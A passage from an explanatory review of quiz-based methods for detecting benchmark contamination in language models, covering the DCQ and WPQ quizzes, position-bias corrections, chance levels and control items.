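The rule may also be stricter than its rationale requires. Maria's name does not affect the answer to the pencil problem, and a model could not use general knowledge to rule out Julia as the buyer's name. A tester could swap such names and treat correct choices as evidence of memory, but would need control items to check whether models simply prefer one name to the other.

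## Fitting the quiz to the format of a dataset

Most benchmark items have several parts, so a tester has to decide which parts to show in the quiz and which of those the perturbing model may reword. In MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on 57 subjects, an item consists of a question, four answer choices and the letter of the correct one. A HumanEval problem has the opening line of a function, a docstring (a plain-English description of what the function should do, often with examples) and a reference solution. In DROP, a test of reading comprehension, an item has a passage, a question and an answer.

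These decisions affect what we can infer from a correct pick. People can post exam questions online without the answers, so a model that recognises a question may never have seen its answer.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows that the result of a recall test can depend heavily on which parts of an item it checks. It counts a HumanEval problem as leaked only if a model reproduces the opening line, docstring and reference solution together. By this standard, Baidu's base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3 per cent of HumanEval but 6.1 per cent of HumanEval+, a later edition of the same problems. The difference is probably because HumanEval+ has rewritten reference solutions. A search for the docstrings alone might have given similar figures for both.

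### Labels and column names in the DCQ

Golchin and Surdeanu include in the quiz the parts of an item that would distort a model's score if the model had seen them in training. For a film review, they include the review and its label. For XSum, they include the summary but not the news article, presumably because the model has to produce the summary in the benchmark.

Each option keeps the column name, such as "Summary:", and the exact label, so every version of the IMDB review ends with "Label: 1 (positive)". The options therefore look like records from the dataset, which may help a model trained on the items in that form.

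The DCQ paper describes the format for classification, sentence pairs and summaries, but not for code. Golchin and Surdeanu have published their input files and intermediate results, so a reader can look up what they showed GPT-4 for HumanEval.

### What the WPQ rewords

Samuel and colleagues adjusted the WPQ to each type of benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the perturbing model reworded |
|---|---|
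| HumanEval | The docstring only |
| DROP | The full passage and the question |
| MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | The item without its answer choices |
| AG News, IMDB and GSM8K | The item without its "answer choices", although these benchmarks have none |

They explain only one adjustment, saying they removed the answer choices "to avoid confusion in the quiz". The likely reasons for the others are easy to guess.

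Code has few safe synonyms. If the perturbing model replaced the Python keyword "return" with "give", the program would not run, and any model that knew Python could reject that decoy. A docstring is ordinary English, so the perturbing model can reword it without breaking the program.

In DROP, the question depends on the passage. If the perturbing model reworded only the question, the options would repeat a long passage and differ in a few words at the end. If it reworded only the passage, the question might contain the word "touchdown" where the passage now has "score". Rewording both avoids these problems, as long as the perturbing model uses the same synonym in both places.

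Each MMLU item has its own answer choices A to D, and the WPQ would also label its four versions of the item A to D. A tested model might answer the exam question instead of picking the original version, and the tester could not tell from a reply of "C" which question the model had answered.

However, removing the choices can make memorisation harder to detect. Some exam questions consist of little more than "Which of the following statements is correct?", with all their distinctive content in the choices. Even if a model has memorised the complete item, the quiz then contains almost nothing for it to recognise.

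Samuel and colleagues presumably removed the labels from AG News and IMDB, as they presumably removed the answers from GSM8K. If so, the DCQ and WPQ quizzes on these benchmarks show different parts of the same items.

The WPQ's printed prompt includes an instruction for the perturbing model to keep all the answer choices in the input text, which seems to contradict these adjustments. The two are compatible if Samuel and colleagues deleted the choices beforehand, because there would then be none to keep. The instruction would still matter for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that includes many multiple-choice questions and is not on their list of benchmarks with choices removed. Samuel and colleagues do not say whether they used this exact prompt for every benchmark, or whether they put the choices back before giving the quiz. Anyone repeating the experiment would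 need to check the code for both points.

*CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem-solving, adapts the quiz to questions from the game *What? Where? When?* by rewording only the question. It offers three wordings and "none of the provided options", so a model guessing evenly would be right 25 per cent of the time. The same recognition rate would be slightly above chance in the DCQ.

### Why HumanEval scores higher than MMLU

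The WPQ's recognition rates differ greatly between benchmarks with different formats:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 3 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 83% | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| MMLU | 68% | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| DROP, test | 57% | 53% | 38% | 38% |

All four models recognised HumanEval more often than MMLU, by between 15 and 61 percentage points. Each rate comes from 100 questions, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about six points. GPT-4's 15-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the other three gaps are far too large for chance to explain.

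One explanation is that the models had seen more of HumanEval in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found the same order in four newer base models, using recall instead of recognition:

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | MMLU items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | under 0.1% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | under 0.1% |

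This makes it more plausible that HumanEval is unusually exposed or unusually easy to memorise. But the figures come from different models, trained later, so they cannot show how much of the WPQ's gap comes from exposure.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 22 points lower on HumanEval than on GSM8K's training partition in the DCQ, but 11 points higher in the WPQ. Exposure cannot explain this reversal, because the model's training data was the same both times, and the reversal is too large to be due to sampling. The way the two studies built or scored their quizzes must have affected the results.

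The untouched code in HumanEval is a possible cause. One problem asks whether "any two numbers" in a list are closer to each other than a "given threshold", and the function's opening line calls its two inputs "numbers" and "threshold". If a decoy asks about "any two values" and a "given limit", the description no longer matches the names in the code, so a model that had never seen the problem could guess that someone had altered it. A label that no longer fits gives a similar clue, but a HumanEval problem may contain several such matches between description and code. MMLU questions have no code to compare with the wording.

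The code might also help a model that has memorised the problem, because a distinctive function name could help it recall the docstring. That would be genuine evidence of exposure. Both effects raise the recognition rate, and the published scores do not distinguish between them.

Length is a less convincing explanation. A longer item gives a model more text to recognise, but DROP's passages are long, and all four models scored 26 to 47 points lower on DROP than on HumanEval. Only two of them scored higher on DROP than on MMLU. Length could still have some effect if the models had seen less of DROP.

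The number of changed words does not explain the gap well either. A decoy that rewords a short docstring and leaves the code alone has a small perturbation distance over the whole item, which should make the quiz harder. A model might find the differences more easily when they are all in one place, but nobody seems to have tested this. More changes also do not reliably bring higher scores. In the multilingual quizzes of Uppadhyay and colleagues, the English version of Global MMLU had the largest perturbation distance, but the seven models recognised on average only 26.1 per cent of its items, compared with 44.0 per cent of the English items in MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K. Samuel and colleagues do not report distances for the WPQ, so a direct comparison is impossible.

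The WPQ data cannot separate the effects of exposure and format, because each benchmark received only one treatment and there were no control items. HumanEval's high rates could come from exposure, clues in the code, or both. MMLU's low rates could mean that the models had seen less of it, or that the questions were hard to recognise without their answer choices.

A tester could check whether HumanEval's format reveals the answer by running the quiz on new programming problems in the same format. If models picked the original docstrings of problems they could not have seen, the format would be revealing the answer, and the tester could repeat the quiz without the code to see whether the code was the clue. Removing the code only from the existing HumanEval problems would not be enough, because a drop in the rate could mean that the models had lost either a clue or an aid to memory. For MMLU,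 the tester could attach the original answer choices to every version of a question, using labels other than letters, and see whether recognition improved.

### The same problems under two names

The dataset name in the instructions can also change the result. Uppadhyay and colleagues could test this because MGSM and AfriMGSM share some English problems from GSM8K. They gave seven models 100 of these problems, identical byte for byte, under each name, and report that nothing else changed.

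The recognition rates under the two names differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was one point for Aya-Expanse-8B and 23 points for Gemma-3-12B. The name a tester gives the dataset cannot change whether a model saw a problem in training, so contamination cannot explain these differences.

A model may know the name MGSM better than the name AfriMGSM. MGSM appeared in October 2022 and AfriMGSM in May 2024, so MGSM had more time to enter training data. The DCQ also instructs a model to choose "none" if it does not know the dataset, which could lower its score on problems it memorised under another name.

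But familiarity should have favoured MGSM, and the average English recognition rate across the seven models was slightly lower under that name (44.0 per cent) than under AfriMGSM (45.7 per cent). The change of name shifted each model's rate by an average of 9.7 points, but the two averages differ by only 1.7, so the rate rose for some models and fell for others. Most of the models also hardly ever chose "none" in the preliminary quiz, so that instruction probably had little effect on them.

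The name might instead change which letters a model tends to choose, and therefore where the DCQ puts the original. That could affect the score even if the model remembered the problems equally well. Some of the difference may also be variation between runs, since Uppadhyay and colleagues do not report repeating the quiz under the same name.

Whatever the cause, small differences between models or datasets mean little. If one model scores ten points higher than another on the same benchmark, the difference could come from how each responds to the name. The largest effect of the name, 23 points, exceeds GPT-4's 15-point gap between HumanEval and MMLU, although it was measured on a different model and different items. The other three models' gaps, of 38 to 61 points, are well above 23.

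Leaving out the name would remove this problem, because the two quizzes would then be identical. But Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that the method relies on the name as a cue. The name indicates which body of text the model should recall, and it defines the correct answer as the version in a particular dataset. A model asked only which version is the original might pick the one that reads best. The cue can matter, as it did when GPT-4 completed the WNLI sentence about the cat.

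A tester could keep the dataset name as a cue and measure its effect by giving the same quiz under the correct name, the name of a similar dataset and an invented name. If the model recognised the originals equally often under all three, the name would not be affecting its score. If the rate rose only under the correct name, the tester would need to repeat the comparison with control items, which are texts the model could not have seen. A similar rise on the control items would show that the name was changing how the model answered, not helping it remember.

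## Asking the question and scoring the answers

Only the dataset and partition names in the DCQ's instruction change between benchmarks. Golchin and Surdeanu run the quiz at temperature zero and limit the reply to one token. The model therefore outputs the letter to which it assigns the highest probability, with no room to reason, explain or refuse. Repeated runs should give nearly the same answers, although Golchin and Surdeanu mention slight variation.

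A model that reasons before it answers needs a different setting, because a one-token limit would cut off the reasoning. *CresOWLve* ran Gemini-3.1-Pro with low thinking effort so that it would rely more on memory. Even then, 13 of its 580 replies to one quiz were invalid.

Like the DCQ, the WPQ runs at temperature zero, and its prompt is almost the same. The one added rule is that the model must give its answer in a final sentence beginning "The correct answer is". This conflicts with the rule to produce only a letter, and it lets the model write before answering. GPT-4 may have deliberated in the WPQ but not in the DCQ, which is another reason to be careful when comparing their scores.

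Versions of the quiz also differ in their options and scoring:

| Quiz | Texts to choose from | "None" option | Place of the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCQ | 4 | Yes | Each rarely chosen position in turn | Highest rate, plus a corrected minimum |
| WPQ | 4 | Yes | Random | Share of correct answers |
| *CresOWLve* | 3 | Yes | Random, between two rarely chosen positions | Average of three runs |
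| Wongso and colleagues | 4 | No | All four positions in turn | Average probability |

### Forced choice and "none of these"

A quiz with no "none" option is a forced choice, because the model has to pick one of the texts. *DE-COP*, the quiz for books, works this way.

Forced choice can reveal weak memorisation that a "none of these" option would hide. Suppose a model has memorised the items in a partition well enough to favour the original wording, but not well enough to identify it with confidence. In a forced choice among four versions, it might pick the original for 40 items out of 100, when guessing would give about 25. If it could answer "none of these", it might do so every time and score zero.

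Stronger memorisation is easier to detect. When Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 only decoys made from AG News training items, it chose "none" for 71 of 100 questions. When they included the originals, it chose "none" for only six.

The "none" option also keeps lucky guesses out of the score, because a model that recognises none of the versions can choose it instead of guessing. A forced choice gives the tester more signal because it reveals even faint preferences. Some of these may be for the version that reads more naturally, so the tester has to separate them from signs of memorisation.

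The effect of offering a "none" option depends on the model. In quizzes made up only of decoys, GPT-4 chose "none" for 31 to 94 per cent of questions, depending on the partition. On six of nine datasets, Llama 2 never chose it. The quiz was in effect a forced choice for Llama 2 but not for GPT-4, so the same score could mean different things for the two models.

### Preferences for a position

The decoy-only quiz also shows which positions a model favours. Any answer other than "none" is a mistake, and the mistakes are far from evenly spread. These are the percentages for IMDB:

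| Model | A | B | C | D | E (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 29 |
| Llama 2 | 33 | 10 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

If a tester always put the original at A, GPT-4 could score 68 per cent on this quiz without remembering any of the reviews. If the original were always at D, GPT-4's strong tendency to choose other answers could hide what it had memorised. The preference for certain positions also changes with the dataset. GPT-3.5 chose A for 55 per cent of the IMDB questions but never for RTE, a benchmark of sentence pairs.

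Position also affects how often a model answers correctly. In an example from *DE-COP*, Claude 2.1's accuracy on the same 34 passages from the first Harry Potter book depended on whether the real passage was option A or option C.

A model that favours option A may be biased towards the letter or towards the first position, and a quiz that uses only one order cannot distinguish the two. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of answering questions from research papers, had this problem with option D, which its system chose for 22 of 50 questions. The study moved the answer texts to different letters, asked again and took a majority vote. A contamination quiz does not need to identify the cause, because moving the original text to another option changes both its letter and its position.

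### The correction step by step

The AG News training set shows how the DCQ deals with these preferences. Golchin and Surdeanu first gave GPT-4 the decoy-only quiz, then replaced the text at position B in two different ways:

| Text at position B | A | B | C | D | E (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four decoys | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| A newly written decoy | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| The original | 6 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

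A position counts as rarely chosen if the model picks it for fewer than a fifth of the questions in the decoy-only quiz, here fewer than 20. B, C and D qualify, but A, with 29 picks, does not. E is not considered because it never holds a text.

Next, GPT-4 took the main quiz three times, with the originals at B, then C, then D. It picked the original in 88, 80 and 75 per cent of the questions respectively. The DCQ reports the highest figure as the maximum level of contamination.

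Putting a newly written decoy at B changed almost nothing, so the jump to 88 did not come merely from changing the text there. GPT-4 was responding to something about the originals. It could still have been responding to how they were written rather than recalling them, since people wrote the originals and GPT-4 wrote both kinds of decoy.

Golchin and Surdeanu avoid position A because picking A out of habit would count as memory. If GPT-4 had memorised 71 of 100 items and answered A for the other 29 out of habit, it would score 100 per cent if the correct answer were always at A. They use the highest rate from the other positions because they think some positions bring out a model's memory less well than others, so a lower rate would understate it.

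### The minimum

The DCQ also reports a minimum, which allows for originals that the model picked only because of their position:

minimum = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ, the observed rate, is the highest share of originals the model picked in the main quizzes. *p*ₑ, the expected rate, is how often it chose the same position in the decoy-only quiz. Golchin and Surdeanu take the formula from the kappa statistic for agreement between raters.

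To derive the formula, suppose that the tested model recognises a share *m* of the items and always picks their originals. For the rest, it picks the original's position at the rate *p*ₑ. The observed rate of picking originals is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*ₑ, and solving for *m* gives the formula.

GPT-3.5 picked the most IMDB originals, 55 per cent, when they were placed at C. It had chosen C for 16 per cent of the decoy-only questions. The minimum is therefore (0.55 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.39 / 0.84, or 46.4 per cent. By this estimate, GPT-3.5 recognised about 46 of the 100 reviews and picked nearly nine of the other 54 because of their position. The DCQ reports a range of 46.4 to 55 per cent.

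The minimum can be too high because a model that has memorised an item may notice that all four decoys are wrong and answer "none". The decoy-only quiz then understates the model's tendency to guess on unfamiliar items.

Suppose a model has memorised half the items and answers "none" whenever it sees only decoys of them. On the other half, it picks position C 30 per cent of the time. Over the whole decoy-only quiz, it picks C for 15 per cent of the questions, so *p*ₑ is 0.15. When the originals are at C, it picks all the memorised ones and 30 per cent of the others, or 65 per cent in total. The formula then gives a minimum of 59 per cent, although the model has memorised only 50 per cent.

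### Why the range is not a confidence interval

The two ends of a range such as 46.4 to 55 per cent are the observed rate and the same rate after a correction for position. The range makes no allowance for sampling, so it is not a margin of error. When the expected rate is zero, the two ends are the same. For GPT-4 on the AG News training set, the formula gives a range of 88 to 88 per cent, even though the other two positions gave 80 and 75 per cent.

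Testing 100 items instead of the whole partition introduces sampling error. The standard error of a rate *p* based on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 55 per cent on 100 questions, that is about five percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 45 to 65 per cent. For a rate of 88 per cent, the interval extends about six points either way.

The minimum is even less certain, because the expected rate is also estimated from 100 questions. If the errors in the two quizzes are independent, the margin of error on GPT-3.5's 46.4 per cent is about 12 percentage points.

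A minimum above zero is therefore not proof of memorisation. On IMDB, the DCQ's range for Llama 2 is 4.4 to 14 per cent. Llama 2 picked the original 14 per cent of the time when it was at B, but it had also picked B in 10 per cent of the decoy-only questions. A difference of four picks in 100 is well within sampling error, so the result is compatible with no memorisation.

Taking the best position also raises the figure. If a model's true rate were 50 per cent at each of three positions and the sampling errors were independent, the highest of the three results would be about four points too high on average. The actual effect of sampling should be smaller, because all three quizzes use the same items. Real differences between positions also lift the highest result above the average. GPT-4's 88 per cent on the AG News training set is seven points above its average for the three positions. Uppadhyay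 and colleagues, who use the highest rate in their multilingual tests, call it optimistic.

A tester could avoid most of this by using half of the items to choose the best position and reporting the rate for the other half. Using more items would also reduce the ordinary sampling error, though halving the margin takes 400 items.

### The right chance level

Uppadhyay and colleagues report 56 average rates, one for each of seven models on each of eight datasets, and 29 of them are below 20 per cent. They treat 20 per cent, the rate for guessing evenly among five options, as the lowest that chance would produce. Their lowest rate is 2.3 per cent, for Phi-4 on AfriMGSM. The first users of the DCQ got similar results. For example, Llama 2 picked only 1 per cent of the originals in SAMSum, a collection of summarised conversations.

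Random variation can take a model's score below 20 per cent on one quiz of 100 questions, but it is very unlikely to bring an average over many languages down to 2.3 per cent. The correction for position bias explains the low average. The DCQ puts the originals in positions where the model chose a decoy less than a fifth of the time, so a model that recognises nothing and keeps the same preferences will pick fewer than 20 per cent of them.

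The relevant chance level is therefore the rate at which the model picks that position when it holds a decoy, *p*ₑ in the formula. In GPT-4's quiz on the AG News training set, that rate was zero for position B. If GPT-4 had picked the original there 6 times out of 100, the difference would have been significant at the 5 per cent level by Fisher's exact test, which is commonly used to compare two proportions in small samples. That result would have fallen below a 20 per cent threshold. However, picking 18 per cent of the originals in a position with an 18 per cent baseline is not evidence of memorisation.

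Phi-4's 2.3 per cent could therefore be at its chance level or slightly above it. The published tables of rates do not show which, because they omit how often Phi-4 chose the same positions when they held decoys.

Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, report both ends of the DCQ's range, which is enough to work out the baseline. They gave the quiz to five models, using questions from Polish specialist medical exams. These are the results for 480 questions without images, with the baseline calculated from the other two figures:

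| Model | Maximum | Minimum | Baseline for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 27.1% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| LLaVA-PLLuM-12B | 24.4% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22.9% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.7% | 0.03% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.5% | 11.3% | 0.2% |

Measured against their baselines, Gemma looks cleaner than Qwen. Gemma picked the originals no more often than it had picked decoys in the same position, whereas Qwen picked 55 originals in a position where it had picked only one decoy. That gap is far too large for sampling error or the choice of the best position to explain. Against a 20 per cent threshold, both models would look clean, and Qwen would look cleaner than Gemma.

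Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that contamination is negligible. That fits Gemma's result well, but the other four models all responded to something about the originals besides their position. They may have memorised the originals or picked up a clue in the wording, and the quiz alone cannot show which.

*CresOWLve* also sets its chance level too high, at the 25 per cent expected from even guessing, but correcting this strengthens the paper's case. In the decoy-only version, Gemini-3.1-Pro chose B for 60 of 580 questions and C for 47. The main quiz put each original at B or C at random, so the chance level was about 9 per cent, the average of those two rates. Gemini picked the original for 72, 73 and 74 per cent of the questions in three runs, and the paper averaged the runs, which avoided the upward bias of choosing the best one. However, the 580 questions were those that Gemini had answered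 correctly in Russian but not in English, so the rate cannot be generalised to the whole benchmark.

### Chance in a random order

If the original is placed at random among four options and the model must choose one, the chance level is 25 per cent, even if the model favours certain positions. A model that always answered A would be right on about a quarter of the questions, because about a quarter of the originals would be in position A.

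A tester who wants to reject guessing at the 5 per cent level needs at least 33 correct answers out of 100. A model that guesses will get 33 or more right in just under 5 per cent of such quizzes, and 32 or more in about 7 per cent. A score of 26 or 30 is therefore not enough to show recognition.

The WPQ's chance score needs a small adjustment because the quiz has a "none" option. If a model recognises nothing and answers "none" for a share *e* of the questions, it picks (1 − *e*)/4 of the originals on average. That is 25 per cent for a model that never abstains and about 7 per cent for one that abstains as often as GPT-4 did on the AG News decoys. A threshold of 33 is therefore safe for any model but may be too strict for one that often abstains.

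GPT-4's WPQ scores were all well above 33 per cent. Claude 3 and LLaMA 2 both scored 29 per cent on MMLU, which is below that threshold, so those two results are compatible with guessing. Samuel and colleagues report the share of correct answers but not the share of "none" answers, which a reader would need in order to set a lower threshold.

Putting the options in random order stops position bias from raising the average score, but the model still has the bias. A model that nearly always answers A will score close to 25 per cent even if it has some memory of the originals, because it will rarely pick the original when it is option B, C or D.

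### Rotating the original through every position

Wongso and colleagues found an extreme case of this in their forced-choice quiz on geographic descriptions. GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97 per cent of queries, and Jev-1.14 in 51 per cent. They asked about each description four times, with the original in a different position each time, and averaged the probabilities the model gave each text.

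Rotation works because it puts every text in every position once, so a fixed preference for a position adds the same amount to each text's total. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) makes this point about a system that chooses between statements about an image.

Here is an invented example of a model that strongly prefers the first option but also leans slightly towards the original:

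| Text in first position | Original | Decoy 1 | Decoy 2 | Decoy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Decoy 1 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Decoy 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Decoy 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.28** | **0.24** | **0.24** | **0.24** |

The model picks the first option all four times, so it picks the original exactly as often as it would by chance. Its average probabilities still favour the original.

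GPT-6 Luna showed a similar pattern. Its single answers matched the original 26.1 per cent of the time, but after averaging, the original was the most probable text for 47.2 per cent of the 200 descriptions. For Jev-1.14, the figures were 28.6 and 38.5 per cent. Neither model favoured the originals significantly less often among unpublished control items, so these preferences are not evidence of memory.

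Unlike the DCQ's correction, rotation needs no preliminary quiz, and it averages over the positions, so the tester cannot inflate the result by choosing the most favourable one. However, the tester has to ask every question four times, and rotation cancels the position bias exactly only if the model's preference for a position is the same whatever the texts say. A model that defaults to the first option mainly when it is unsure does not meet that condition.

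Averaging also requires the model's probabilities. Decision models return them, but a closed chatbot may return only a letter. A tester can still rotate the options and count the picks, which works reasonably well for a model with mild preferences. For a model that answers A in 97 per cent of cases, the count would be near 25 per cent whether or not it had a weak memory of the item.

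## Clues that reveal the original without memory

Even when a tester has dealt with position bias, a model may recognise the original by its style. The perturbing model replaces words that the author chose to suit the sentence, and the replacements often fit a little less well. Samuel and colleagues object that decoys can keep the meaning of the original but lack its natural fluency, which may lead a model to pick the original even if it has never seen it. The quiz would then overstate contamination.

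Signs of machine editing could also reveal the original. Language models tend to favour certain synonyms, and a tested model that can detect this pattern could reject the versions that show it, however fluent they are. The DCQ's hint that only one option has the exact wording encourages this, since a model that remembers nothing can still look for the text that seems unaltered.

Shared wording can also reveal the original, regardless of how fluent the options are. Testers make each decoy by changing some of the original's words, so the original tends to share more wording with the other options than any decoy does. In the Premier Inn question, two options have "announced" and two have "investing", but only the original has both. Although all four sentences fit the facts equally well, a reader who had never seen the summary could find the original by comparing their wording.

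The IMDB film review shows the same pattern in a longer text. If we line up the original with two of its decoys, there are twelve places where two versions agree and the third differs, and the one that differs is always a decoy. It is unclear whether models use this clue, but they are given all the options when they answer.

### Were the WPQ's scores too high?

Samuel and colleagues suspected that clues like these had inflated their own results. In each of their 13 quizzes, which covered material as varied as film reviews, school science and computer code, GPT-4 picked the original in 57 to 83 per cent of the questions. They call the scores of GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 3 unusually high across most benchmarks and suggest that the models may have recognised the alterations. Their suspicion is reasonable because a flaw in the decoys could raise scores on every quiz, whereas we might expect some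 benchmarks to have leaked much more than others.

The scores for GSM8K's training and test partitions also suggest that models can identify the original without memory. GPT-4 scored 72 per cent on both partitions, Claude 3 scored 90 per cent on the training partition and 91 per cent on the test partition, and LLaMA 3 scored 68 and 70 per cent. Developers have good reason to train on the training partition and avoid the test partition, so if the scores depended on memory alone, the training scores might be higher. However, both partitions are on the web, so both may have leaked into the models' training data.

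Other scores are harder to explain by a general ability to spot edited text. Claude 3's scores ranged from 29 per cent on MMLU to 91 per cent on GSM8K's test partition. A clue in the wording could explain that range only if it were far more obvious in some benchmarks than in others, which is possible but cannot be determined from the scores alone.

### The fresh-decoy test

The DCQ paper's best response to this objection is its test with newly written decoys. On 100 questions from the AG News training partition, GPT-4 picked position B 88 times when that position held the original and never when it held a new decoy. Golchin and Surdeanu ran the same test on the AG News test partition and two WNLI partitions, and GPT-4 picked the originals significantly more often each time.

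GPT-4 was not necessarily remembering the originals, however, because the new decoys were as machine-edited as the ones around them. The table gives the number of picks at position B that each explanation would lead us to expect:

| Basis for GPT-4's choice | New decoy at B | Original at B |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual choice of position | Few | Few |
| Memory of the original | Few | Many |
| Natural wording or signs of editing | Few | Many |
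| Overlap with the other options | Few | Many |
| **Observed picks out of 100** | **0** | **88** |

The experiment rules out only the first of the four explanations. GPT-4 often chose "none" in the decoy-only quiz, but this does not distinguish between the other three, because a model that noticed signs of editing in all four texts might also answer "none".

A tester could put a human-written rewording in position B instead. If GPT-4 chose it often, the model would probably be responding to human writing. If it didn't, the result would be inconclusive, because a person who has to swap words for synonyms may also produce awkward sentences. A better comparison would use texts that someone wrote freely and the model has never seen.

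### Comparing with control items

To test whether a model can identify originals without memory, it can be quizzed on control items that resemble the benchmark's items but that it has not seen. The same perturbing model writes the decoys, with the same prompt and settings, and the quiz format is the same. In a forced choice among four options, with position bias averaged out, the tested model should pick the original about 25 per cent of the time unless other clues reveal it.

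If the rate on control items is well above 25 per cent, the texts must contain some other clue. The benchmark's items probably contain it too, so only the difference between the benchmark and control rates is evidence of exposure. The tester does not need to know what the clue is, which is useful because fluency, signs of editing and overlap are hard to separate.

Golchin and Surdeanu have some evidence of this kind. They found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely picked the original on unseen items, but they did not run that test on GPT-4.

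The quiz on geographic descriptions by Wongso and colleagues shows how much a control can change the conclusion. They used 200 published descriptions and 200 control items, and put each original in all four positions in turn. The models had to choose the text that "appears word for word in a publicly released dataset". These are the results:

| Model | Measure | Published | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
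| GPT-6 Luna | Original ranked first after averaging | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Single answers that matched the original | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Average probability of the original | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Jev-1.14 | Original ranked first after averaging | 38.5% | 31.0% |
| Jev-1.14 | Single answers that matched the original | 28.6% | 30.6% |
| Jev-1.14 | Average probability of the original | 0.266 | 0.266 |

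GPT-6 Luna chose the original at the same rate, 47.2 per cent, on the benchmark items and the controls. This is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but because the controls gave the same rate, it is not evidence of contamination. Wongso and colleagues conclude that surface clues shared by both sets explain the preference, but they do not identify the clues. Overlap may be one, because decoys that raise or lower a number's digits leave the original in the middle.

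Jev-1.14 ranked the original first 7.5 percentage points more often among the published items than in the other set. Wongso and colleagues used McNemar's test for paired results and obtained a p-value of 0.16, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 16 per cent of the time if the model treated both sets alike. When the model gave a single answer, it chose the original slightly less often among the published items.

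With only 200 items in each set, the test could have missed a modest amount of memorisation. Rough 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gap run from −2 to 17 points for Jev-1.14 and from −10 to 10 points for GPT-6 Luna.

The control items also had a weakness. Wongso and colleagues built each one by joining a location's coordinates and address to the list of places near another location. The combinations were new, but the parts came from published descriptions, so a model that had memorised the exact coordinates could recognise them in both sets. This would raise both rates and hide the memorisation. The result shows no sign that the models had memorised whole descriptions, but it is weaker evidence on whether they had memorised parts.

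Wongso and colleagues also quizzed the models on the opening instructions of the benchmark's prompt, setting the original against three rewordings. GPT-6 Luna gave the original an average probability of 0.48, and Jev-1.14 gave it 0.72. The researchers treat this as inconclusive because they tested a single text with no control, and the models may have given the original a higher probability only because its wording is more fluent.

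### Recent books as controls

Unseen books are easier to find than unseen benchmark items, because a model cannot have learned from a book that did not exist when its training data ended. *DE-COP* uses 165 books, treating those published by the end of 2021 as possible training data and those from 2023 onwards as controls. It leaves out books from 2022 because some models may have been trained on text from that year.

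For each book, the tested model answers questions about an average of 34 passages, with the four options for each passage presented in all 24 orders. A book counts as probable training data only if the model identifies its passages significantly more often than those of the control books. For five models whose probabilities were available, the AUC averaged 0.921, where 0.5 is chance.

*DE-COP* also tested research papers, which are a common source of training data. With 25 papers from 2023 and 25 from before 2022, the AUC was 0.908 for Claude 2.1 and about 0.73 for both LLaMA-2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B.

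The ten people who tried the book quiz picked the real passage 34 per cent of the time. This suggests that the paraphrases contained few clues that people could use. But language models may detect patterns that people miss, and a later study found that some models are much better at this task.

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied the method to 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the publisher's paywalled text. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the paraphrases and gave the quiz to three OpenAI models.

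The table lists measurements of how often a quiz-taker can find the original without remembering it. The most relevant are the models' results on books published after their training data ended. Chance is 25 per cent in every row.

| Who took the quiz | Texts | Alternatives | Found the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | Older and recent books | Paraphrases | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Later O'Reilly books | Paraphrases | 31% |
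| GPT-4o mini | Later O'Reilly books | Paraphrases | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Later O'Reilly books | Paraphrases | 78% |
| Jev-1.14 | Geographic control items | Changed digits | 31.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Geographic control items | Changed digits | 47.2% |

Memory may account for some of GPT-4o's 78 per cent rate, because two of its five control books turned out to have been partly available before its training data ended. Those two books supplied 891 of the 1,977 control paragraphs. Even if GPT-4o had identified every original in them, it would have needed to identify about 60 per cent of those in the other three books to average 78 per cent overall. So it could often tell a human-written passage from paraphrases without having seen the passage.

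None of the quizzes in the table used synonym swaps, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how much of a DCQ or WPQ score comes from such clues. A paraphrase changes whole sentences and probably gives a model more to notice. Still, the rise from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o is a reason not to compare models by their raw scores. A more capable model may score higher because it is better at recognising human writing, even if it has seen no more of the benchmark.

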